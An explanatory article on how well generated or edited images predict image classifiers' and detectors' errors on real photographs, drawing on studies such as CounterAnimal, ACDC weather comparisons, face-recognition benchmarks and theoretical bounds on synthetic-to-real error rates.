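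Each drop also combines results for all ten kinds of object, whose proportions change with the setting. Cars make up 23% of the night photographs but 12% of the daytime ones. For some kinds of object, models appear to do better at night. Kattakinda and Feizi attribute this to bad weather, most of which is in the daytime photographs.

Sometimes the object changes along with the setting. ImageNet's only two aeroplane classes are airliners and warplanes, but a photograph of a plane on water usually shows a seaplane. The same kind of confounding shift occurred when Stable Diffusion put empty plates on grass.

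NICO++, a larger collection from 2022, has more than 200,000 photographs in 80 categories. Many categories share context labels, such as grass, water and dim light, so it would be a good source of matched photographs. However, researchers mainly use it to train models on some contexts and test them on others. The scores depend on the training method, so they don't measure how much accuracy an existing ImageNet classifier loses.

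### Polar bears on grass

For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a set of photographs from the wildlife website iNaturalist. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal and removed those with wrong labels, hidden animals or animals that filled too little of the frame. They labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each class, they kept the two backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, if the difference was more than 5 percentage points. This left 13,100 photographs in 45 classes. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

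| Model | Easier background | Harder background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M (used to choose the backgrounds) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
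| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

The first row overestimates the typical effect. An average class has about 160 photographs on the easier background and 130 on the harder one, so the difference between the two accuracies has a margin of error of up to 12 points. When the best and worst of several backgrounds are picked, part of the measured gap is therefore due to chance. The other 20 CLIP models, which were not used to pick the backgrounds, lost between 9.4 and 24.2 points. Those figures are better estimates, though models similar to the one used for picking will tend to fail on the same backgrounds. The selection is much milder than ImageNet-D's, because Wang and colleagues kept whole groups of photographs, including those the model classified correctly.

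The more common background is sometimes the harder one. Sea lions, for example, are harder to recognize in water, perhaps because a swimming sea lion is mostly hidden. Grass is the harder background for 11 of the 45 classes and the easier one for 15. An average drop in accuracy on grass across many classes, like those published for ImageNet*, can therefore be small even if grass greatly changes accuracy for individual animals.

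Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute this. They hid parts of each photograph from CLIP ViT-B/16 to find which regions its answer depended on, then checked whether those regions belonged to the animal or its surroundings. The model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with easier backgrounds and 46.6% of those with harder ones, but they attribute only 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the second to the background. By those figures, background-driven errors make up 1.4 of the 14.5 extra errors per 100 photographs. Across both groups, most errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

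This method could miss some of the background's effect. If a model normally uses water to help recognise flamingos, it loses that clue when the flamingo is in the air. It may then mistake the flamingo's shape for another bird's, and the method would count this as an error about the animal.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the effect of the background more directly by removing it from both groups of photographs before classifying the animals. For two of the CLIP models, the accuracy gap between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points, so something else about the animals or the photographs must explain most of the drop for those models. Pose is a likely candidate, since a flamingo against the sky is usually flying. A generated image of a standing flamingo against a blue sky may match the prompt but lack what makes the photographs hard to classify.

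### Photographed and edited backgrounds side by side

No published study seems to report a model's accuracy drop on both generated images and photographs of the same class in the same setting. ImageNet* nearly makes this comparison possible because it has the same classes as ImageNet and includes grass and snow settings. CounterAnimal has 15 classes whose harder background is grass, snow or water. A tester could run one classifier on both sets and compare its results on, say, polar bears on grass.

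For now, the nearest comparison is between broader tests that share a model. Agarwal and colleagues made one of these, COVAR, by taking 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using the image-editing model Emu2 to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds. The table compares it with two sets of photographs and with ImageNet-E, which edits the backgrounds of animal photographs:

| Model | Test | Changed images | What changes | Drop |
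|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CounterAnimal | Photographs | Easier to harder background, 45 animals | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | COVAR | Edited photographs | Original to new background, 33 mixed classes | 23.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | CounterAnimal | Photographs | Easier to harder background, 45 animals | 15.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | FOCUS | Photographs | Common to uncommon location, ten broad classes | 20 points |
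| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-E | Edited photographs | Original to more complex background, animals | 13.4 points |

CLIP's accuracy drops about 7 points more on edited images than on photographs, while ResNet-50's drops 2 to 7 points less. The designs of the tests could explain differences this small. COVAR compares edited images with untouched ImageNet photographs, so its published drop includes any damage done by the editing itself. In ImageNet-E, just passing photographs through the generator lowered a CLIP model's accuracy by 4.9 points. A similar loss in COVAR would explain about two thirds of CLIP's 7-point difference.

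COVAR also uses stranger backgrounds than CounterAnimal. It puts animals and vehicles in kitchens and on railway tracks, whereas CounterAnimal shows wild animals in places where people actually photographed them. Backgrounds accounted for 15.6% of CLIP's errors on COVAR and 6.7% on CounterAnimal. But Wang and colleagues chose CounterAnimal's backgrounds because a CLIP model did badly on them, which makes the drop on photographs larger than it would be for typical backgrounds. FOCUS is more lenient than the other tests because it accepts any breed of dog as "dog". ImageNet-D isn't in the table because its images were selected for being misclassified.

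The two papers' rankings of the models agree better. The papers appear to have 11 CLIP models in common, though the image resolution may differ for one. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on CounterAnimal's harder backgrounds and on COVAR's edited ones is 0.78. But the models rank in exactly the same order on CounterAnimal's easier backgrounds as on its harder ones, so the correlation with COVAR is 0.78 there too. COVAR may therefore show which models are generally better, rather than which handle unusual backgrounds best.

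### The same street in different weather

Driving scenes allow closer matching because a car can return to the same street in different weather. ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, has photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each paired with a photograph of the same place in normal conditions. The road and buildings are the same in both, but the traffic may differ.

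That difference can be large enough to reverse the result. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, on ACDC. The detectors scored higher on some of the bad-weather sets than on the clear set. The clear photographs had more small objects, which are harder to detect. A fairer test would compare objects of the same type and similar size.

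*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors only on clear daytime scenes to isolate the effect of fog, rain, snow and night, but a difference in traffic between the clear and bad-weather test images would still affect the scores. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) instead keeps the labelled scenes fixed while varying weather and light, then maps the conditions under which each detector still meets a required score. Keeping every car in place requires artificial weather, so the results still need checking against real bad weather.

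In March 2026, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues used ACDC to judge how realistic artificial weather looks, in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*. They took 40 clear-day photographs and had four generative image editors add fog, rain, snow or darkness. They also tried two older programs that apply fixed rules, such as lowering the contrast for fog. Three chat models judged whether each result looked real and kept the original scene. The table shows how often they accepted the images:

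| Images | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Edited by Qwen | 94.8% |
| Edited by Gemini | 90.2% |
| Edited by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% |
| Edited by Flux | 62.6% |
| Best rule-based program | 26.3% |
| Real photographs, fog | 99.2% |
| Real photographs, rain | 93.3% |
| Real photographs, snow | 91.7% |
| Real photographs, night | 100% |

Judges accepted Qwen's rain images as often as real photographs of rain, and its snow images slightly more often than real photographs of snow. But they saw each edited image beside its original and checked both the weather and the scene, whereas they saw the real photographs alone and checked only the weather. Ruck and colleagues point out that generated weather may also score well because it is more extreme than much real weather. Light rain may hardly show in a photograph. If the editing models always produce a downpour, a test using their images would overstate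 how much ordinary rain harms a detector's performance, even if the images look real.

The judges also disagreed. The Gemini judge accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 85.0% of Qwen's images, while the other two accepted 99.7% of Qwen's images and about 94% of the real ones. On a second measure, based on CLIP, even the best editors' images were much further from typical real photographs of the same weather than other real photographs were. Ruck and colleagues chose the real photographs by weather rather than by place, so part of that distance could come from differences between the streets shown.

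Qwen and GPT-Image-1 usually failed because they changed the scene. Based on the published rates, scene changes led to rejection in about 3% of judgements for Qwen and 11% for GPT-Image-1. Such changes matter in a stress test because if a car has been deleted from the image, a detector that correctly reports no car would be marked wrong.

Ruck and colleagues compared only realism and ran no detectors, so their results don't establish whether a detector makes as many errors in generated fog as in real fog. They cite a 2019 study by von Bernuth and colleagues, which they describe as finding that artificial snow and fog harmed detection about as much as real weather did. But that study rendered the weather from a 3D reconstruction of each scene, without a diffusion model.

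The closest comparisons for diffusion models are the weather tests described earlier, which Loiseau and colleagues ran on pixel-labelling models and Dünkel and colleagues ran on a classifier. Neither team compared the drop in detector performance at the same places, and no study with diffusion images seems to have done so.

Experiments that train detectors on generated images are only indirect evidence, because generated rain can help train a detector even if it causes far more or fewer errors than real rain. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used a diffusion model to add weather to training images. On real images, this reduced the performance gap between conditions for one detector, Faster R-CNN, but detectors from the YOLO family did not benefit as much.

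### Common objects in photographed and rendered scenes

Chat models also generally did worse on synthetic images than on photographs in Common-O Bench, a benchmark introduced in *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025). It shows a model two scenes and asks which objects appear in both. About 45% of its 10,586 questions use photographs the researchers took with their phones, and the rest use synthetic images. The best models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, answered about 35% of all questions correctly.

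The synthetic images came from Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, not from a diffusion model. They show 3D models of objects, so the objects present in each image are known exactly. Missing objects, a common fault of diffusion images, are therefore unlikely to explain the lower accuracy.

Ross and colleagues matched the photographed and rendered sets on the number of objects, from three to seven, and included views of each scene from several angles. They did not match backgrounds or the objects' relative sizes. The rendered scenes include surfaces such as green marble, and a rubber duck can be as large as a remote control. The lower scores could come from these oddities, from the rendered look, or from both. Photographing some of the same objects on similar surfaces would help separate these causes.

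The scoring can also make a small difference in perception look large. An answer counts as correct only if the model names every shared object and no others. Suppose a model makes eight independent yes-or-no decisions, one for each listed object, and gets 90% of them right on photographs and 85% on rendered images. It will then answer 43% of the photograph questions correctly but only 27% of the rendered ones, so a 5-point difference per object becomes a 16-point difference per question. The smaller gap between the sources for the weakest models doesn't show that they handle rendered images better, because several of them answered fewer than 5% of all questions correctly, which left little room for a gap.

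## What theory allows and what comparisons across many models show

Even without matched photographs, a low error rate on generated images can mathematically guarantee a low one on real images, but only under conditions that current generators probably don't meet. Comparisons across many models are more encouraging, but they mostly show that generated images can separate good models from bad ones, which is less than a stress test usually has to do.

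### When the generator can produce every real image

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study classifiers that are trained on generated images and then used on real ones. Success depends heavily on whether the generator can produce every kind of photograph the classifier will be used on. The proportions can differ from those in reality, but no kind can be missing.

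Let P be the distribution of real photographs of a class in some context, and Q the distribution of generated images of the same class and context. The photographs lie within the synthetic distribution if every set of images with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P. Each image x then has a density ratio w(x), which is its density under P divided by its density under Q.

Let e(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong on image x. The real error rate R is the average of e(x) over photographs. A tester who knew the density ratios could also compute it from generated images, by weighting each one by w(x):

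R = E_Q[w(x) × e(x)] ≤ C × S

Here S is the synthetic error rate and C is the largest density ratio. If C is 5, a synthetic error rate of 2% means the real error rate is at most 10%. The same inequality applies to correct answers, so a synthetic error rate of 95% means the real one is at least 75%. With the same C, a synthetic error rate between 20% and 80% puts no limit on the real one.

Odunlami and colleagues also cover density ratios that have no maximum, as long as a suitable average of them is finite. Their argument gives a weaker limit when applied to error rates. For example, if the root mean square of w is 2, a synthetic error rate of 1% guarantees only that the real error rate is at most 20%.

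These limits assume that an image has the same correct label wherever it came from. Invalid images break this assumption, because their recorded labels are wrong.

### When real images lie outside the generator's range

Suppose a generator copies photographs exactly, except that one corner pixel always has an odd brightness value in the copies and an even one in the photographs. Nobody could see the difference, yet no image belongs to both sets. A classifier that uses this pixel could label every copy correctly and every photograph incorrectly.

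The distributions of synthetic and real images are mutually singular if some set of images has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. Odunlami and colleagues prove that when this holds, a flexible enough classifier can have weights that give almost the lowest possible error on synthetic images and almost the highest possible error on real ones. Adding synthetic test images can't expose the problem, because the generator never makes the images on which the classifier fails.

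Even very similar distributions can be singular. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average difference that can be achieved by pairing generated images with real ones. In the corner-pixel example, this distance is at most one brightness step in one pixel, yet the two error rates can differ by 100 percentage points.

A generator may also cover only some of the real photographs. If a share m of them lies outside its range, and C is the largest ratio of real to synthetic density for the rest, then R ≤ C × S + m, where R and S are the failure rates on real and synthetic images. Suppose 30% of real photographs of dogs in water show only the head, and the generator never produces such images. The synthetic test gives the same result whether the classifier gets all of that 30% right or all of it wrong.

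### Limiting how fast the answer can change

The corner-pixel classifier works only because its answer flips when one pixel changes slightly. Odunlami and colleagues restore a guarantee by ruling out such jumps with a Lipschitz condition. For two classes, let f(x) be the model's score, positive for the first class and negative for the second, and let f\*(x) be the true log-odds of the first class. Under the condition, f changes by at most L per unit of distance between images, and f\* by at most L\*.

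Around each generated image that the classifier gets right, there is then a ball in which the classifier must still give the best possible answer. Its radius is

r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f\*(x)| / L\* )

If the score is 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it can't change sign within 1.5 units. If the true log-odds are 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit, the correct answer can't change within 0.5 units. The ball's radius is the smaller of these two distances, 0.5. The real error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at most the share of photographs that fall outside all the balls.

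This holds even if the generator never produces a realistic photograph, but it is hard for a tester to use. Nobody knows how fast the true log-odds change from one image to another. The balls are also tiny, because ordinary networks can change their answers after alterations too small to see, while a photograph and a generated version of the same scene usually differ in most of their pixels.

Odunlami and colleagues also derive a limit that uses the Wasserstein distance W. Let K be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on generated images between the true label probabilities and the model's, and let M be a constant that combines the limits on how fast these two sets of probabilities can change. The real error rate can then exceed the lowest achievable one by at most √(2(K + M × W)). If K is 0.01 and M × W is 0.04, this limit is about 32 percentage points. Odunlami and colleagues call the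 steps behind it very pessimistic and prefer the limit based on balls.

### From training a model to testing one

Some of these results apply only to training, so they don't help with testing a classifier trained on photographs. For example, Odunlami and colleagues show that when the density ratio is bounded, their upper bound on excess error on real images shrinks at the same rate with more synthetic training images as with more real ones.

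The other results, which are the weighting formula and the limits based on balls and on the Wasserstein distance, hold for any fixed classifier, however it was trained. The negative result also applies, since it concerns which classifiers can exist, but for most stress tests the more relevant danger is the opposite one, that the test greatly overstates the classifier's fragility. A classifier trained on photographs has learned to classify photographs correctly, but its training doesn't control its answers on generated images. If the two sets don't overlap, it could be right on every photograph and wrong on every generated image.

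### Big cats and bears from four generators

Odunlami and colleagues tested whether real and generated images overlap in practice, using all 10,400 training photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four recent generators used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, while the slower HunyuanImage 3.0 made 1,000 images.

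A detector trained to tell real images from generated ones succeeded almost perfectly for every generator. This suggests that the distributions barely overlap, though it doesn't prove that they are mutually singular. A detector can also rely on traces of compression or resizing that are unrelated to how the objects in the image look.

The next experiment created a worst case by training a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. The classifier's error rate was about 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

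Given these two figures, the weighting formula's bound, R ≤ C × S, holds for this classifier only if C is at least 99.25 / 0.5, or about 200. With C that large, the bound doesn't limit the real error rate once the synthetic rate is above 0.5%. A tester who reports 3% errors on generated bears therefore can't use the formula to rule out any real error rate from 3% to 100%.

Odunlami and colleagues stress that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. It had to learn from mislabelled photographs, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for reversing its answer when it detects a camera image. Whether synthetic tests work therefore depends on how ordinary networks behave, which the theory doesn't predict.

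### Ninety networks trained on generated images

Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks only on generated images, then tested each one on new generated images and on photographs. The networks came from 14 families, including ResNets, vision transformers and simpler designs, with depth, width and other settings varied at random.

For each generator, the error rates on synthetic and real images had a strong linear relationship. The squared correlation, r², reached 0.92 for Qwen-Image, so a straight line fitted to the synthetic error rates accounts for 92% of the variation in the real ones. This is good evidence that networks don't usually behave like the adversarial one, but r² doesn't show whether the two error rates are equal.

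The 90 networks were trained on generated images, so the images in the synthetic test were familiar to them and those in the real test were not. Stress tests usually examine models trained on photographs, for which the reverse is true. Training on one kind of image and testing on the other can give very different results depending on the direction. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 reached up to 96.86% accuracy on images from modern generators. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, classifiers trained on generated images did badly on photographs.

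The relationship also held only within each generator. Across the 13 generators in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, the rank correlation between accuracy on generated and real images is about −0.77, so the classifiers that did best on their own generator's images tended to do worst on photographs. The experiment by Odunlami and colleagues also didn't vary the context, so it can't show whether errors on images such as bears in snow would match.

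### Why many models fall on one line

Earlier work on photographs found similar linear relationships. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test images with its accuracy on a different but related set. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original, the linear fit had an r² of 0.996.

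A straight line fits best after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, models with those accuracies would score 0.7 and 1.4 on the new images, which correspond to accuracies of about 76% and 92%. Accuracy on one set then predicts accuracy on the other almost exactly, even though the two accuracies differ throughout this range.

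Distance-based theory doesn't explain this pattern. A typical result bounds the difference between the two accuracies by some distance between the distributions, so it guarantees a good prediction only when that distance is small and the accuracies are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues instead propose a simple model in which the images of each class form a round cloud of points. If the new images shift the clouds in a random direction, unrelated to the classifiers, the accuracies of linear classifiers fall close to a line.

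Models' accuracy on one set of images isn't always linearly related to their accuracy on another. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. For CIFAR-10, a linear fit between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on copies with plain random noise had an r² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. A tester therefore can't assume that the relationship will be linear for a new generator or context.

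The model also does not hold if someone chooses the shift after seeing how the classifiers behave, as in searches for the worst prompt and test sets selected for failures. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. The trend bends sharply because ResNet-50 was the surrogate, the model used to select the images, so the trend across the 25 models tested on ImageNet-D could also partly reflect its surrogates.

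### Does robustness to artificial damage carry over?

If better models do better on every test, any two tests will agree to some extent. Taori and colleagues therefore removed the effect of general quality. They first fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the changed images from accuracy on ordinary ones, using models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy:

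effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

Suppose that one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original images to 75% on the changed ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the changed images, but if β(90%), the accuracy expected on those images from a model that starts at 90%, is 82%, it does 6 points worse than expected.

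Taori and colleagues tested whether ImageNet models that were more robust to artificial damage were also more robust to new photographs. They compared 204 models. The artificial tests altered existing photographs, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, and did not use diffusion models. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to these corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs. For adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that cause errors, the correlation was −0.05.

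Despite these figures, a particular artificial test could still predict results under a particular real condition, because Taori and colleagues averaged results over many corruptions and ImageNet-V2 isn't a collection of noisy or foggy photographs. They found that some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted results on new photographs better than others, but none predicted them consistently.

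*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) compares more closely matched real and artificial images. The researchers collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr in 100 ImageNet classes and compared error rates on them with those on artificially blurred photographs. The table shows a ResNet-50 and five versions of it trained differently. AugMix and DeepAugment are ways of distorting training images.

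| Model | Error, artificial blur | Error, real blur | Artificial minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% | +6.3 points |
| With more training images | 59% | 54.8% | +4.2 points |
| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | −0.4 points |
| With DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | +0.8 points |
| With both distortions | 45% | 51.7% | −6.7 points |
| With adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% | +2.4 points |

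Nine of the ten models tested come out in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This leaves out a ResNet-152, whose published average doesn't match its scores on the separate kinds of blur. The few models that swap places have real error rates that differ by 0.2 points, far too little to measure with 1,000 photographs.

The artificial test measures the size of the improvement much less accurately. Using both distortions reduced the ResNet-50's error rate by 20 points on artificial blur but only 7 points on real blur. The test also overstated the error rate of the ordinary ResNet-50 and understated that of the improved one, so subtracting a fixed number couldn't correct both.

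Hendrycks and colleagues conclude, contrary to Taori and colleagues, that artificial corruptions can track real ones. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Hendrycks and colleagues found that artificial blur predicted how models ranked on real blur, while Taori and colleagues found that an average of many corruptions didn't predict robustness to ordinary new photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the distortions hardly helped with a change of country. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of shop in North America had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France. To learn about snow, testers should therefore compare generated snow with real snow rather than rely on an overall robustness score.

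### How a high correlation can hide bad predictions

Suppose that the real error rates of a large group of models have a standard deviation of 14 points. The synthetic test adds the same constant to every model's rate, plus an error of its own for each model with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then

r² = 14² / (14² + 4²) = 0.92

which equals the best result that Odunlami and colleagues found. Now take two models whose real error rates differ by 2 points. The test's errors for the two models combine to a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so the synthetic test puts the better model first only 64% of the time. A coin would manage 50%.

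The correlation also depends on which models the tester includes. If the tester includes only the leading models, whose real error rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, r² falls to 3² / (3² + 4²), or 0.36. The images and the test's errors haven't changed, but the comparison no longer includes the weak models that made the correlation so high.

Even if error rates on synthetic images and real photographs correlate perfectly across models, the synthetic test can be wrong about how error rates differ between contexts. In the invented figures below, it adds 10 points to every model's error rate on the beach and halves every model's error rate in snow.

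| Model (invented) | Beach, real | Beach, synthetic | Snow, real | Snow, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Middling | 40% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Strong | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% |

In each context, the correlation between real and synthetic error rates is exactly 1. But every model makes more errors on snow than on the beach in photographs, and fewer in generated images. A developer who trusted the synthetic test would collect beach photographs when the model needed more snow photographs. Averaging the two contexts would hide the mistake, since the averages are also perfectly correlated.

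A high correlation may also reflect the models' general quality rather than how they handle the particular context, as it may for the edited images in COVAR. It is fairer to test whether generated images predict real performance better than ordinary photographs do. They did for night scenes in the tests by Loiseau and colleagues.

### Rankings of face recognisers

In the largest recent comparison of rankings, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They used seven real datasets and 12 synthetic ones, some of which were made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method than diffusion. One of their measures is the equal error rate, which is a model's error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects matching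 pairs. The table gives average correlations with the seven real datasets.

| Synthetic dataset | How the faces were made | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | Diffusion with 3D face models | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Vec2Face | GAN | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| CemiFace | Diffusion | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | GAN | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| ControlFace10k | Diffusion | −0.31 | −0.38 |

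SynMulti-PIE has a fairly high Pearson correlation but is useless for ranking the models. A few very weak models could produce this pattern by raising the correlation even if the dataset puts the rest in no useful order. CemiFace has almost the same Pearson correlation as the two best datasets but ranks the models much less reliably.

Neither a dataset's intended use nor its visual similarity to real photographs identified the best test. SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k were made specifically for testing, while MorphFace and Vec2Face were meant for training. CemiFace is closer to the real datasets than MorphFace or Vec2Face is, by the Fréchet inception distance that Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed with a face-recognition network.

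The study judges the synthetic datasets by how well the real ones agree with each other, which is sensible because no two sets of photographs rank models identically. On the strictest measure, which allows no false matches, each real dataset's average rank correlation with the others was between 0.58 and 0.78. Two synthetic datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, averaged 0.79 and 0.77 with the real ones. This comparison slightly overstates their agreement because they are the best of 12 candidates tested on the same models.

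The generated images again ranked the models well but didn't reproduce their error rates. On MorphFace, the equal error rate differed from the rate on real photographs by an average of 3.6 points. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected matching pairs when the threshold let only one in 1,000 pairs of strangers pass. The rank correlations were then 0.88 for MorphFace and 0.90 for Vec2Face, but the rejection rates were off by an average of 12.3 and 11.0 points. A buyer could use either dataset to shortlist models, but not to estimate how many people the chosen model would wrongly reject.

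### Good on average, poor in fog

Unlike these face datasets, a study of street scenes tests separate contexts. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes. They compared the models' scores on Cityscapes photographs altered by fixed rules, rather than by a diffusion model, with their scores on ACDC photographs of real bad weather.

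| Artificial condition | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones in relative comparisons. For a carmaker worried about fog or darkness, the results for each condition matter more. The correlation for fog is 0.349, so scores in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. The poor result for night is less surprising, since changing a picture's brightness doesn't add headlights, reflections or camera noise.

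Artificial snow predicted scores in real snow well, even though the two looked quite different to people. Artificial frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the photograph, predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did. Test images therefore do not need to look realistic to rank models correctly, and a realistic appearance is not a reliable sign that they will.

Diffusion models may do better on the conditions where fixed rules failed. Loiseau and colleagues found correlations for night and fog more than twice as high as those for fixed rules. The two teams used different models, so their results don't directly compare the methods. Testing the same models with both kinds of alteration, applied to the same ACDC photographs, would show how much of the improvement comes from the generator.

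## How faults of image generators move the measured error rate

In some comparisons, models made more errors on generated images than on photographs, and in others they made fewer. One reason is that different faults in the generators push the error rate in different directions. Some images lack the requested object, which adds errors. Others lack the context or show the object too clearly, which removes errors. These faults can offset each other within one test, so an error rate close to the rate on photographs doesn't prove that the images were good.

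### Pictures of the wrong thing

Let q be the share of images in a test that are valid, meaning that they show both the requested object and the requested context. Then:

observed error = q × (error on valid images) + (1 − q) × (error on invalid images)

Wiles and colleagues estimated how often Imagen draws the wrong object by generating ten pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Of these 2,000 pictures, 3.95% did not show the requested class, but only 1.45% showed something from a different WordNet family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. The smaller figure matters more for their test because the test does not count confusions within a family as errors.

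Suppose a generator draws the wrong object in 1.45% of images, and each of these counts as a classifier error. If the classifier errs on 3.5% of valid images, the observed error rate is 0.9855 × 3.5% + 1.45%, or about 4.9%. That is only 1.4 points too high, but about 30% of the apparent failures a tester would keep are the generator's mistakes. This share grows as classifiers improve. For a classifier that errs on 1% of valid images, almost 60% of the apparent failures would be invalid.

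The 1.45% average is a poor guide to the rate for any one class. Porcupines were the only class that Imagen consistently got wrong. The classifier's total error rate on plain Persian cats was 0.11%, so if every picture of the wrong object counts as an error, at most about one cat picture in 900 showed the wrong object. Generators are more likely to make mistakes when a prompt combines several objects. For example, Wiles and colleagues show a picture generated from a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, and it contains the lemon but no saltshaker.

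When the generator leaves out the requested context, the measured error rate falls, because the picture is then an ordinary image of the object. If a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary dogs and 15% of dogs in snow, but 40% of the "snow" pictures contain no snow, the measured error rate is 11%. Snow then appears to lower accuracy by 6 points instead of 10.

Missing objects distort the measured accuracy drop mainly when they are more common in the tested context than in ordinary images. With the same true error rates of 5% and 15%, if the dog is missing from 1% of the ordinary images and 10% of the snow images, the measured drop is about 17.5 points instead of 10. If the dog is missing from 10% of both sets, the measured drop is 9 points.

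### Invalid images among the failures

Searching for failures raises the share of invalid images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues measured this in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on two ImageNet classes. They started from images that a VGG19 classifier labelled correctly. A program then made random changes to the generator's starting noise, kept the versions that the classifier was least sure about, and repeated this until one was misclassified. Two crowd workers judged what each resulting image showed.

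| Class | Initial size of the changes | Misclassified images | Confirmed as the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | Small | 86 | 39 (45%) |
| Teddy bear | Large | 87 | 46 (53%) |
| Pizza | Small | 71 | 65 (92%) |
| Pizza | Large | 73 | 63 (86%) |

The workers did not confirm about half of the teddy bear failures, so the classifier may have been right to stop calling those pictures teddy bears. A check on realism would have missed most of these cases, because both workers saw some real-world object in at least 92% of the pictures. Because the two classes differ, a validity rate measured on pizzas is also a poor guide to the rate for teddy bears.

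Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found a more extreme case with older generators. One tool altered pictures of house numbers until a classifier no longer gave the original digit. People still recognised 90% of the results as house numbers, but only 9% of those showed the original digit. The rest had turned into other digits, which the classifier may have read correctly.

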